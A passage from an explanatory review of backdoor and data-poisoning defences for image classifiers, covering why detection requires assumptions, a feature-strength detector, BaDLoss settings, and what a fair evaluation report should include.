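Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every backdoor defence must make some assumption, because a trigger can be an ordinary feature. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class made the network more likely to classify that picture as a cat.

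An honest collector who likes pictures of cats in hats could have produced a dataset equivalent to the attacker's. A detector that receives only the dataset has to give the same answer in both cases, so it either wrongly flags the honest collector's data or misses the attack.

Some triggers work without poisoning because networks learn them as features from clean data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

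The argument rules out a detector that works for every dataset and every trigger without further information. A defence can still use information from elsewhere. For example, a person can see that a frog has been mislabelled as an airplane, and a trusted source can supply pictures of cats without hats. A defence can also limit the effect of a few examples without deciding which are malicious, as voting methods do. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that this too relies on an assumption, that each feature needed for good accuracy appears in enough examples.

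A trainer could also decide that hats shouldn't determine the class, whoever added them. That would solve the cat problem, but applying the same rule to antlers would remove a useful way to recognise deer.

Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector, which assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, needs a way to measure strength. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average confidence in the given label for examples that have feature $\phi$, when $k$ of the training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

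$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A successful backdoor must have high strength at some point, because the model's confidence in the attacker's label rises from low to high. If another feature with the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

The defence estimates these strengths using 100,000 models trained on random parts of the data. In eight tests on CIFAR-10, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

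The assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature fits a single attacker who wants the most effective backdoor possible. Two attackers who poison the same number of images can't both have the strongest feature, and an attacker may also settle for a weaker backdoor that works often enough. The indistinguishability argument therefore doesn't rule out detection, but it limits a detector's results to cases where its assumption holds.

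### Settings that depend on knowing the attack

A test by Khaddaj and colleagues shows how knowing the attack can improve a result. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a random half of the data contains about 1,250 poisoned images. The model had already learned the backdoor from that many images, so adding another had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero.

The researchers found the problem by looking at the strength of the known backdoor, and switched to random subsets of 30%. The measured strength then separated poisoned from clean examples with a score of 99.3%, up from 60.9%, where guessing scores 50%. They also removed 20% of the data instead of the usual 10%, because this test's data contained more poison. A trainer who didn't know which images were poisoned would have had no direct way to make these choices.

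BaDLoss has a similar setting, the share of images to remove. Alex and colleagues chose 40% by comparing clean accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10, then used the same share on GTSRB and Imagenette. The results on those two datasets are therefore a better guide to what a trainer could expect. The share still affects the result, and a trainer who expects little poison might choose a lower share.

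Using default settings for every defence avoids tuning it on the attacks used to test it, but can disadvantage defences designed for other data. Abad and colleagues recommend giving each defence the same amount of tuning. Researchers could also tune on one group of attacks and report results on another.

### What a fair report contains

- The worst result should appear beside the average. D-ST's average attack success of about 25% in the five-defence comparison concealed one attack that succeeded almost every time. The same applies to clean accuracy. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, studied a repair method that raised overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.72 points while accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally large classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points.

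- Repeated runs show how much of a result is luck. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied noticeably for more than half. For a triggerless attack that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 11 points with 20 trials and 5 points with 100. Even if an attack fails in all 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

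- A clean-data control shows what the defence costs when nobody has attacked. The report also needs an undefended network trained on the poisoned data with the same settings, to show that the attack works without the defence.

- An adaptive attack should target the defence's main assumption. The researchers should check that it succeeds without the defence and that the poison still breaks the assumption when the defender trains a new network.

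- The cost includes computing time, trusted data and discarded examples. Besides its trusted images and discarded data, BaDLoss needs a detection run 30% as long as the final training. In Abad and colleagues' tests, three defences, including the defensive trigger with reversible labels, failed to finish within ten hours in some settings.
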